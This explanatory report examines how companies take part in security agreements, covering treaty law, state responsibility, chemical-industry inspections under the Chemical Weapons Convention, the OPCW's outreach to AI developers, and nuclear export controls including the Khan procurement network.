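# Companies and other non-state actors in security agreements, from private military firms to AI developers

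## What does it mean for a company to take part in a security agreement?

In a security agreement, states promise one another to give up, limit or guard certain weapons, materials or technologies, usually with some way of checking that they do. Governments negotiate and sign these agreements, but private companies control much of what they cover. Chemical companies own the plants that could make the ingredients of a nerve agent. Private military firms employ armed guards in war zones. A small number of companies, known as frontier AI developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, in data centres that they own or rent. International lawyers class all of these companies as non-state actors. The term covers any body that is neither a state nor an organisation of states, so it also includes trade associations and armed groups.

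Suppose a government promises its neighbours that nobody on its territory will make nerve agent, or that nobody will train an AI model above an agreed size. A company runs the chemical reactors or the servers, so to keep its promise the government needs to know what the company is doing and have the legal power to stop it. If the neighbours want to send inspectors, someone at the company has to let them in. Yet the company itself has promised the neighbours nothing. It could sign the agreement too, but whether that would work depends on what kind of document it is.

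### Who can be party to a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, applies only to treaties between states (Article 1). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a pact, a protocol or a convention can qualify. It defines a "party" as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Diplomats usually write this as "State Party".

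Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). Unless they intended otherwise, it applies to each party's entire territory (Article 29), which is why a government's commitments can cover a privately owned data centre. A government cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform the treaty (Article 27). If no statute gives its officials the power to enter the data centre, the government has to pass one or answer to the other parties.

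A company might look for an opening in Article 3 of the Vienna Convention, which concerns agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", meaning bodies other than states that can hold rights and duties directly under international law. The Convention does not govern such agreements, but it preserves whatever legal force they have. When several states and another such subject join one agreement, the Convention's rules still apply among the states. A second Vienna Convention, from the United Nations (1986), deals with treaties to which international organisations are parties "as subjects of international law distinct from States". Its Article 3 also excludes agreements with yet other subjects while preserving their legal force. Neither convention lists who those other subjects are.

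*Reparation of Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) is the leading authority on how a body other than a state becomes a subject of international law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, gave this advisory opinion after attacks on people working for the UN. Among those killed was Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator, whom gunmen shot in Jerusalem in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could itself bring an international claim against the state responsible.

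The UN Charter did not settle whether the UN was an international person, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from the UN's purpose. "The subjects of law in any legal system are not necessarily identical," the court wrote, and their nature depends on what the community needs. Member states had given the UN organs and tasks of its own and had undertaken to assist it. They had also made agreements with it, such as the 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, that are hard to make sense of unless the UN can hold rights. Nor could the UN do its work if every claim needed joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. The court concluded that the UN is an international person but not a state. A state has the full range of international rights and duties, while a body like the UN has those that its purposes and functions require. The judges agreed unanimously that the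 UN could claim for harm to itself, and voted eleven to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim.

The opinion supports the view that international law has no closed list of subjects and that states can add to it, but it doesn't discuss companies and is easy to read too much into. The UN got its standing from a treaty in which states gave it public tasks, whereas a company gets its legal personality from being registered in a particular country. On the Court's reasoning, a company of any size or influence would have only the international standing that states had chosen to give it, even if it were a developer with more computing power than most governments.

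Three years later, in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice had to consider whether an agreement between a company and a state was also a treaty. The Persian (later Iranian) government and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a firm incorporated in Britain, had concluded an oil concession in April 1933. Iran's parliament ratified it, and the British government later called it a "convention". Britain took Iran to court after Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes over treaties or conventions that it had accepted after ratifying its declaration to the Court in 1932. Britain therefore argued that the concession was not only a contract with the company but also a treaty with Britain, because the League of Nations had mediated the quarrel that led to it.

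The International Court of Justice found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It rejected the argument that the concession was also a treaty between Britain and Iran, calling it "nothing more than a concessionary contract", even though parliamentary ratification and international mediation had made it resemble a treaty in many ways. Britain was not a party to the contract, so neither state could claim anything from the other under it. The League of Nations' involvement did not change this, because Britain had gone to the League to protect one of its nationals, and the matter ended there once the company had its new contract.

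A company cannot join an ordinary treaty as a State Party, and its contract with a government does not become a treaty just because the subject is important or other governments helped arrange it. But states can give a company rights and duties under an international arrangement. They often grant rights. For example, many investment treaties allow a foreign company to bring an arbitration claim directly against the government of the country where it has invested. States impose duties on companies less often. In this report, a "direct party" is a company that takes on obligations in its own name and answers for a breach directly to the other parties or to an international body, rather than through a state.

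### How treaty duties reach a company through national law

Most security agreements rely on national implementation, in which each state uses its own laws to make companies do what the treaty requires of the state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requires every State Party to adopt the necessary legal measures, report them, and name or set up a National Authority to deal with the organisation. Each state must also write the treaty's prohibitions into its criminal law. According to the OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must oblige "natural and legal persons", which includes companies, to report to the National Authority the facts that the state needs for its own declarations. Plants that produce the listed chemicals face national controls and reporting rules as well as OPCW inspection, according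 to *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority.

The company and the state have separate obligations. A national statute requires the company to report to an office of its own government, while the treaty requires the state to submit a declaration to the OPCW. If the company lies, it breaks national law, and the state may unknowingly submit a false declaration.

Judges have described the mechanism in more general terms for deep-seabed mining, where a company needs a state to sponsor it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) is an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), and "the Area" is the seabed beyond national waters. The Centre for International Law (2019), a research centre in Singapore, highlights a passage in which the judges explained that treaty rules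 bind only subjects of international law that have accepted them. Mining contractors have their legal footing in domestic law, so the rules become effective for them through the sponsoring state's "responsibility to ensure" that they comply with their contract and the law of the sea convention. The chamber treated this as a duty of due diligence. The state must have suitable laws and make a serious effort to enforce them, but a contractor's breach does not automatically put the state in breach.

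The treaty's effect on the company then depends on the state that has to enforce it. If that state lacks inspectors, a statute, or the will to use either, other governments can complain to it, but the treaty gives them no claim against the company. This matters more in industries where a government regards companies as national assets, because it then has a reason to press them gently. Governments could plausibly see a leading AI developer that way.

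### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

A state that neglects its inspectors is responsible for that neglect. In other cases, the law treats a company's act as the state's own, and the state is responsible for it as if officials had done it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Lawyers generally treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing.

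By default, international law does not hold a state responsible for private conduct, though in theory it could do so for everything the state's citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission explained that the law avoids this to limit responsibility to the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

Under an exception in Article 5, a company's conduct is the state's if national law empowers the company to exercise some governmental authority and the company is using that authority at the time. In the Commission's examples, private guards act for the state when they detain and discipline prisoners under a court sentence, and a railway company with police powers does so when it polices, but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages. Whether the state holds shares in the company is not decisive. Under Article 7, the state is responsible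 for a company acting in this public capacity even if the company exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The Commission called Article 5 a narrow category because a law that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation is not enough. A licence to train a large AI model would presumably be only a permission of this kind.

Under Article 8, whatever a company's legal powers, its conduct is the state's if it is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in doing the thing complained of. Courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In Nicaragua's case against the United States over the US-financed contra rebels, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operations and held that heavy subsidies were not enough. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later required only "overall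 control" in the *Tadić* case. The Commission played down the disagreement, pointing out that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal guilt and which rules of war applied.

State-owned companies are treated like private ones, so a state is not responsible for a company's actions merely because it owns the company. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, an arbitral tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible because nobody had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Other rulings have held states responsible when they used their ownership or control of a company to bring about a particular result.

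Most AI development therefore counts as private conduct. A developer that trains a model for its own customers acts for itself, and under the reasoning in *Nicaragua* this would be true even if it received generous public subsidies. If a defence ministry instructs the developer to train a model that a treaty forbids, the government has broken the treaty. Ordinarily, though, the state can be responsible for failing to prevent what the company did. The Commission gives the example of a crowd seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the crowd's actions as such, but it is responsible if it did not take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

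### Five roles and four tests

Between being a stranger to an agreement and being a direct party to it there is a good deal of room. Companies and other non-state actors have filled at least five roles, which run in ascending order of formal standing:

1. Consulted expert. AI companies take part in international talks on AI, but states have kept the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation, as Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found.
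2. Inspected site. A chemical plant admits international inspectors because its state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.
3. Signatory of a separate code. Private security firms signed an industry code of conduct in 2010, two years after a group of states had agreed the Montreux Document on private military companies in war.
4. Operator under contract. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, for years did part of that work under a contract with the US government.
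5. Direct party. Some armed groups have signed a pledge against landmines in their own name and accepted outside monitoring of it.

A company with more standing in a security agreement can be less constrained than one with less standing. The chemical plant on the second rung has signed nothing, yet it may face stricter checks than a firm on the third rung that has signed a code. So it helps to ask the same four questions about every arrangement: who signs, who is bound, who checks, and what follows a breach. The third question concerns verification, the collection and checking of evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement.

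States sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each state binds the companies that run chemical plants through a national statute. A company reports to its state's National Authority, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to the plant. If the company breaches the rules, it faces prosecution at home, and the state must answer to the other States Parties.

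The 1933 oil concession was almost the opposite case. The company signed as the government's equal, the contract bound them both, and no outside body was responsible for checking that either complied. The contract provided for arbitration of breaches, but in 1951 the British government complained that Iran was denying the company that remedy. Without arbitration, the company had little recourse. According to the Commission's later commentary, a state's breach of a contract violates international law only if there is something further, such as a denial of justice in the state's own courts. The company had signed its agreement, which no chemical plant has ever done, but when Iran abandoned the contract, the company's home government could not get the case heard.

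## How did the chemical industry come to be inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993, after about two decades of talks in Geneva, and came into force in 1997. It lets international inspectors into ordinary commercial factories, and it reached further into private industry than any earlier arms control treaty. A 1987 missile treaty had given Soviet teams access to two contractor-operated factories in the United States, and nuclear inspectors visited a fairly small number of civilian plants. By contrast, the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of world capacity, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

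Negotiators had little choice but to include commercial chemical plants in the inspections. A nuclear weapons programme needs large, specialised factories, but almost any country can make chemical weapons with commercial equipment and chemicals that have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be converted into mustard agent in one step. Satellite images can't show whether a plant is making the solvent or the weapon, so inspectors have to go inside.

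### Why companies came round

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and later lobbied successfully to keep the Senate from ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment found that public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced manufacturers that weapons contracts could badly damage their image. The larger firms began to keep their distance from chemical warfare.

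In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made such weapons, so they had no sales to protect. They also wanted to help write the treaty rather than be handed one they disliked, and they knew that opposing a ban on nerve gas would look bad. The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984, must have made them more anxious about their reputation. In October 1987 the association's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and senior executives from ten large companies met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved issues in the negotiations. By 1990 Occidental Chemical was refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas weapons.

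Chemical companies supported a ban on weapons they had stopped making, so they had no sales to protect. This probably matters most for comparisons with other industries. A frontier AI developer that accepted a limit on training large models would be limiting its main product.

Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons without agreeing to inspections. Before 1989 the world's major producers were divided over inspections, largely because they feared for their industrial secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Governments objected to private sales, which had helped spread chemical weapons during the 1980s. In September 1989 some 400 delegates met in Canberra for the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment put the number of countries represented at more than 60, while the Los Angeles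 Times reported 70 governments. The industry delegates represented companies with about 95 percent of the world's chemical production.

After months of preparatory bargaining, those delegates issued a statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and calling for the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons plants. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work with governments towards a ban. The Los Angeles Times reported that developing countries were the last to agree, because they worried that a ban would hold back their economies. Iran and Iraq, which had recently fought a war with chemical weapons, supported the statement, while Libya and Syria boycotted the conference. Australia's chief industry delegate said that the world's chemical industry had never made a joint statement before.

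The Canberra statement put no duty on any company. It mattered more for the standing industry forum that followed, which met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how chemical plants work. By then governments were also testing inspections at working plants, and American officials held one such trial early in 1989. Diplomats could learn from a trial what inspectors need to look at, and companies could learn what a visit might reveal. Will Carpenter, who chaired the US association's working group on the treaty, later said that the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality".

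### What the companies changed, and what they wanted for it

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the industry forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive an inspection can be, and with much of the procedure for visits to commercial plants. Inspectors give advance notice and leave after a fixed time. A government can negotiate a "facility agreement" with the inspectors that sets the terms of visits to a particular site. The industry also contributed to the treaty's annex on confidentiality. It is less clear how far companies influenced the tonnage thresholds below which a plant has nothing to report.

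Managed access is the most useful of these protections for a plant manager. These inspection rules let a site protect secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to see. A manager may cover equipment, log off a computer or put away papers. The manager's side must then make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way that nothing hidden breaks the treaty.

Companies sometimes argued for more inspection. In June 1991 the American chemical industry association and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to widen the system. The draft at the time focused on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of any plant in the world capable of making a chemical weapon or its ingredients. Each plant would face a small chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would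 share the burden. The US government liked the idea at first but came to worry that it would expose some sensitive military sites. It pushed for a narrower definition of the plants covered, as did some developing countries. The final text allowed wider inspection than the earlier draft, but not as wide as the companies had asked for.

In return for their support, companies wanted equal treatment across countries and strong protection for trade secrets. American companies also wanted their government to exempt company data from freedom of information requests and to pay for damage if an inspector abused his position. Trade gave companies another reason to back the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment expected exports between members to become somewhat freer. After three years, members also had to stop selling certain ingredients to countries outside the treaty. A chemical company whose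 government stayed out could lose suppliers and customers.

### Which plants have to report

The ban covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including those not yet invented, but reporting and inspection depend on lists. The treaty's three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other "discrete organic chemicals", a term that includes most carbon compounds. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the thresholds and time limits as follows.

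| Class | Examples | Declaration above, per year | Inspection above, per year | Notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent, ricin | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | Set in the facility agreement |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
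| Other production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A member state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection against attack. The Schedule 2 rules cover companies that use the chemicals as well as those that make them, so a car maker or a paper mill may have to file reports. Many smaller firms did not know this. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars about the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part.

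### One plant's inspection

Suppose a British company makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a solvent that is on none of the three schedules. Early each year, the company enters its production figures in the online database of the UK National Authority, an office in the energy ministry. The National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It combines their figures into a national declaration, which it sends to the OPCW over a secure link. The treaty requires the declaration within 90 days of the end of the year, and Britain filed its 2024 figures on 18 March 2025. States must also declare the activities they expect at Schedule 2 and 3 plants in the coming year, at least 60 days before that year begins.

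For 2024, 69 states with something to declare met the deadline and another 21 filed late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Some states may not be collecting the figures properly. By governments' own account, 192 of the 193 member states had a National Authority by July 2025, but 27 had reported no law to implement the treaty, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Inspectors can only be sent to a solvent plant that appears in a declaration, so a missing law can keep all of a country's solvent plants from being selected for inspection.

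OPCW staff then choose sites partly at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what they know about each plant. If they pick the solvent plant, they give the British government 120 hours' notice. The government calls the company, and the managers have five days to get their records together and decide what to cover up. Even with that much warning, it would be difficult to clean every trace of a nerve agent out of a working plant.

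The inspectors arrive with British officials as escorts. Managers brief them on the site and its safety rules for up to three hours, and then the team has 24 hours to compare the plant with its declaration and check for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors have a right to enter the site, but managed access applies inside the plant that makes the solvent, and they need agreement to enter other plants there. They may also take samples, as they did in 2025 at one of the three British plants of this type that they visited.

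Before leaving, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the managers and the officials. The British government receives the final report and can attach comments before the report goes to the head of the OPCW. The OPCW made five routine visits in Britain in 2025, including two to government facilities at Porton Down, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that none left any issues unresolved.

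Companies had feared that inspectors would steal their secrets, since the teams are multinational and a member might come from a country with a competing industry. The Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1993 that inspections would add only slightly to the risk, because a spy has many easier ways into a chemical company. Experience seems to have confirmed this. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the industry's world body, the International Council of Chemical Associations, for the treaty's 2008 review conference, reported no major problems with how the OPCW handled confidential information. The paper makes many other complaints, such as about sampling methods and national rules that differ from one country to the next, so it would presumably have mentioned a leak.

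### The inspection that nobody has asked for

Routine inspections are a weak way to catch a determined cheat, and the chemical industry has never wanted them to be a stronger one. The International Council of Chemical Associations described them as a way to build confidence and wrote that governments should pursue alleged violations through a separate procedure, the challenge inspection.

Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, and it gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It can then use managed access, however, and may take days to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

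No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The reason is hard to prove, but the incentives are fairly clear. A request amounts to a public accusation. If the host has moved the evidence, the inspectors find nothing and the accuser looks foolish, perhaps after revealing what its intelligence services know. The host might also respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. Governments can quietly ask each other for explanations, and the OPCW sent special missions to investigate the use of chemical weapons in Syria instead. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted that governments would not "waste" a challenge on an ordinary factory that routine inspectors could visit anyway.

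The industry's case for light routine checks assumed that more intrusive challenge inspections would be available whenever someone had real suspicions. Governments have not used challenge inspections in almost thirty years, so no company has undergone one, though the possibility may still deter some cheating.

### How often inspectors come

The treaty limits how many routine inspections one country can receive in a year at its Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities combined. The limit is 3 plus 5 percent of the sites that the country has declared in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. For a country with *N* such sites:

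limit = the lower of 20 and (3 + 0.05 × *N*)

A country with 200 sites can receive at most 3 + 10 = 13 inspections a year. For a country with 1,000 sites, the formula gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the ceiling of 20 applies. A country reaches the ceiling at 340 sites. Beyond that, new plants add no inspections and so reduce the chance that inspectors will visit any one plant. If the OPCW used its full allowance, a site in the first country could expect a visit about every 15 years and a site in the second about every 50. A country with only 20 sites could receive four inspections, or one per site every five years. Companies asked for equal treatment in 1991, but under this system a plant's chance of inspection depends a good deal on which country it is in.

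British figures suggest that the limit affects the number of inspections. In 2024, 70 organisations filed declarations in these two classes, and inspectors made six visits. The limit was 6.5, assuming each organisation had one site. In 2025, 66 organisations filed, and inspectors made three visits against a limit of 6.3 on the same assumption. The pandemic had a larger effect than the limit. Britain's industrial inspections, including those of Schedule 2 plants, fell from seven in 2019 to one in 2020, then reached nine in 2024 before falling again.

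The OPCW had planned 241 industry inspections a year across all member states. A draft budget for 2026 cut this to 210, with a return to 241 in 2027, according to India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council. India objected that the OPCW could afford all 241 without a larger budget.

In 2026 the OPCW ran short of money. In September, *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduced a letter in which chemical weapons experts said the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for that year, about a fifth of the budget. According to the letter, the OPCW's financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections from mid-August. On 23 November the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing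 budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). She also warned that the OPCW might suspend operations from 1 January, according to *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (Kommersant, 2026). Companies pay for their own paperwork and preparation, but governments pay for the inspectors, so one large government's arrears can reduce inspections everywhere.

### Why biology went the other way

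The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable system. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and plants, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not fix it, and the talks collapsed. The convention now has 189 members but still no inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

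American drug companies often get much of the blame for the failure of the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their trade association opposed routine visits, and it had a better case than the chemical companies. In biotechnology the valuable secret may be a living organism, and an inspector could carry one away on a swab. Drug companies also never helped negotiators write rules they could accept, as chemical companies did after the 1989 Canberra conference. The US government cited the risk to confidential business information among its reasons for rejecting the protocol.

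American officials also objected that the protocol would not catch cheats and that visits could expose the country's defences against biological attack. The first objection has some force. Tonnage thresholds work tolerably well for chemicals, but someone with a few grams of bacteria can grow a dangerous quantity in days and then sterilise the equipment. The draft had already conceded a good deal to industry. Visits would be few, with long notice, and hosts would have wide control over what visitors could see. European drug companies had similar secrets to protect, but their governments supported the text.

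The chemical talks are another reason to doubt that companies decided the matter. American negotiators in Geneva often spoke about trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting national security information from foreign spies was "a much greater problem". In 1991 the US government, worried about military sites, wanted fewer places open to inspection than the companies did. The drug industry's opposition probably made it easier for Washington to say no in 2001, and an industry campaign in favour might have made it harder. On the evidence, though, the government had enough reasons of its own to refuse.

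### What the OPCW has asked of AI companies

Because of AI, the OPCW has a new set of companies to deal with. Chemists use AI to plan how to synthesise a molecule and predict how toxic it will be, and the same tools could help someone with less training design a chemical weapon. A working group of 15 experts, some of them from technology and chemical companies, studied the problem during 2025. The OPCW published their findings in March as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

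All sixteen of the group's recommendations are for the OPCW or its member states. The group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are. The OPCW should try to make those companies aware of the risks and encourage them to govern their products actively. It should also build partnerships with AI developers, talk regularly to the companies behind automated laboratories, and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. The OPCW (2025) recorded that, in an earlier discussion, some members had also wanted to promote self-regulation and "safety by design" among developers of chemical AI.

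Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests or consult anyone before releasing a model. Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist to test what its models can do, and OpenAI has reportedly sought someone similar, but these specialists report to their employers. However, a developer that knowingly helped a customer make nerve agent would be committing a crime in any country that has properly implemented the treaty. The treaty does not require developers to declare their AI models or open them to inspection, because its reporting rules are based on quantities of chemicals.

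So far the OPCW has relied on meetings and advice. In June its annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful uses of chemistry was about AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). At an international workshop in Hangzhou in September, a Chinese vice minister offered to help develop AI tools that any country could use to support the ban, Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reported.

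The OPCW has given more specific guidance to the companies it already knows. At the member states' annual conference, it launched guidelines to help chemical suppliers check who their customers are and spot suspicious orders, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). The guidelines are for businesses that ship chemicals, but a company that sells access to a synthesis-planning model could ask its users many of the same questions.

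## What do companies do in nuclear export control?

In the nuclear trade, a company usually has to act when a potential buyer first makes contact, much earlier than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which involves a company when inspectors arrive at its site. If a stranger emails to ask the price of four hundred vacuum valves, for example, the sales office must work out whether the valves need an export licence and whether the buyer is who he claims to be. Governments write the rules and issue the licences, but licensing officers see only the orders that companies send them.

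### A club of governments

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of 48 governments that have agreed on common guidelines for selling nuclear goods. Companies cannot join. Seven governments began the talks in London in 1975, after India set off a nuclear explosion using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. The guidelines are not legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus, so any one government can block a change. The group has no secretariat. Each government, rather than the group, decides under its own law whether a company may ship, according to the group's account of itself in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The document was published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

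The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and equipment specially designed for them. Exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) in the buyer's country. The Dual-Use List covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. Members added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make nuclear items that were listed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until then. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), made on the group's behalf, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export clause covers neither dual-use goods nor technology such as reactor designs.

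When a member refuses a licence for a dual-use item, it notifies the other members, which agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. A buyer refused in Germany should therefore find it harder to buy the item from Japan. But if a German company turns the buyer away itself, it never applies for a licence, and the German government has no refusal to report to the other members.

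### What an exporter has to do

Suppose a company makes pressure transducers, gauges that measure gas pressure in chip factories and also in uranium enrichment plants. It first classifies the product by comparing the gauge's materials and accuracy with the entries on its country's control list. If the gauge is on the list, the company needs a licence to export it. The company also has to screen the buyer. It can check names against government warning lists, but it should also question orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as two hundred precision gauges for a furniture importer.

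A gauge that falls just outside the list may still need a licence. In 2004 the NSG added a "catch-all" control for unlisted goods that are, or may be, meant for a nuclear weapons programme. National laws usually apply it when the government has warned the exporter or when the exporter knows of the intended use. Because the legal test depends partly on what the company knows, a careless company has a reason not to ask how its goods will be used.

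The NSG has also published guidance for companies. The British government drafted it with help from British firms and a research project at King's College London, according to the college's *NSG publishes good practice guidance* (2013). Under the guidance, companies should vet enquiries as well as firm orders, consult officials before dealing with a suspicious buyer, share information about illicit attempts with security agencies, and promote the same practices among their suppliers. Member governments endorsed a revised version in 2025, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices* remain voluntary for companies, which must still comply with national export law.

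Large nuclear companies mostly know their export control duties, but smaller firms and university researchers often do not, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Export Control ICP Guidance Material* (2017). This is a problem because a covert buyer may seek out a small machine shop.

Companies also help governments decide what belongs on the control lists. In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) changed the temperature range at which it controls turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it through a turbine, to match their actual operating temperatures (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Manufacturers are an obvious source of such detail. The US Commerce Department has standing committees of industry experts for this purpose, and the NSG held its fourth workshop with industry in April 2024. Governments choose which companies attend the workshops, and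 the companies have no vote.

A new entry can take effect at different times in different countries. The NSG publishes changes each year and sends them to the IAEA for formal publication every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to follow. A company in one country might therefore have to apply a 2023 change well before a competitor abroad that could wait until April 2026.

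### How the Khan network bought and sold a centrifuge plant

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 to 1975 for an engineering firm that did research for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. Urenco uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Thousands of centrifuges together can make fuel for a power station or, with further processing, material for a bomb. Khan took home centrifuge designs and, at least as usefully, the names of the companies that made the parts.

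Pakistan bought equipment for uranium enrichment from European companies, often openly. The Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie sold it several thousand tubes of high-strength steel. CORA Engineering in Switzerland built equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges, and the British subsidiary of Emerson Electric supplied inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The export lists of the 1970s named enrichment plants but omitted many of their components, so sellers could argue that they needed no licence. Britain began to control the inverters only after a member of Parliament asked about the sale in 1978.

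By the late 1990s Khan was selling as well as buying. Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and no single factory made one. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, helped divide the work among companies in several countries.

| Company | Country | What it supplied | Was the country in the NSG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMI Precision Engineering | Malaysia | Aluminium centrifuge parts | No |
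| Bikar Metal Asia | Singapore | Aluminium for the Malaysian factory | No |
| Tradefin Engineering | South Africa | Piping to feed and remove uranium gas | Yes, from 1995 |
| ETI Elektroteknik and EKA | Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Yes, from 2000 |
| Trading companies | United Arab Emirates | A false destination for the goods | No |

The Malaysian factory shipped four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that its managers had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The managers could have believed this, because one precisely machined aluminium cylinder looks much like another and a Swiss engineer working for the network supervised production. Tradefin's owner, by contrast, knew what he was building. South African police found the finished piping in eleven shipping containers.

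Licensing missed the Libyan order for several reasons. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had no comprehensive NSG-style export controls. Where controls did exist, a licensing officer might see a power supply bound for a trading company in Dubai, with nothing in the paperwork to connect it to Libya or to the other parts. Some sellers also knowingly took part in the plan. Better screening would have helped only with companies that the network had deceived, and perhaps with those that preferred not to know.

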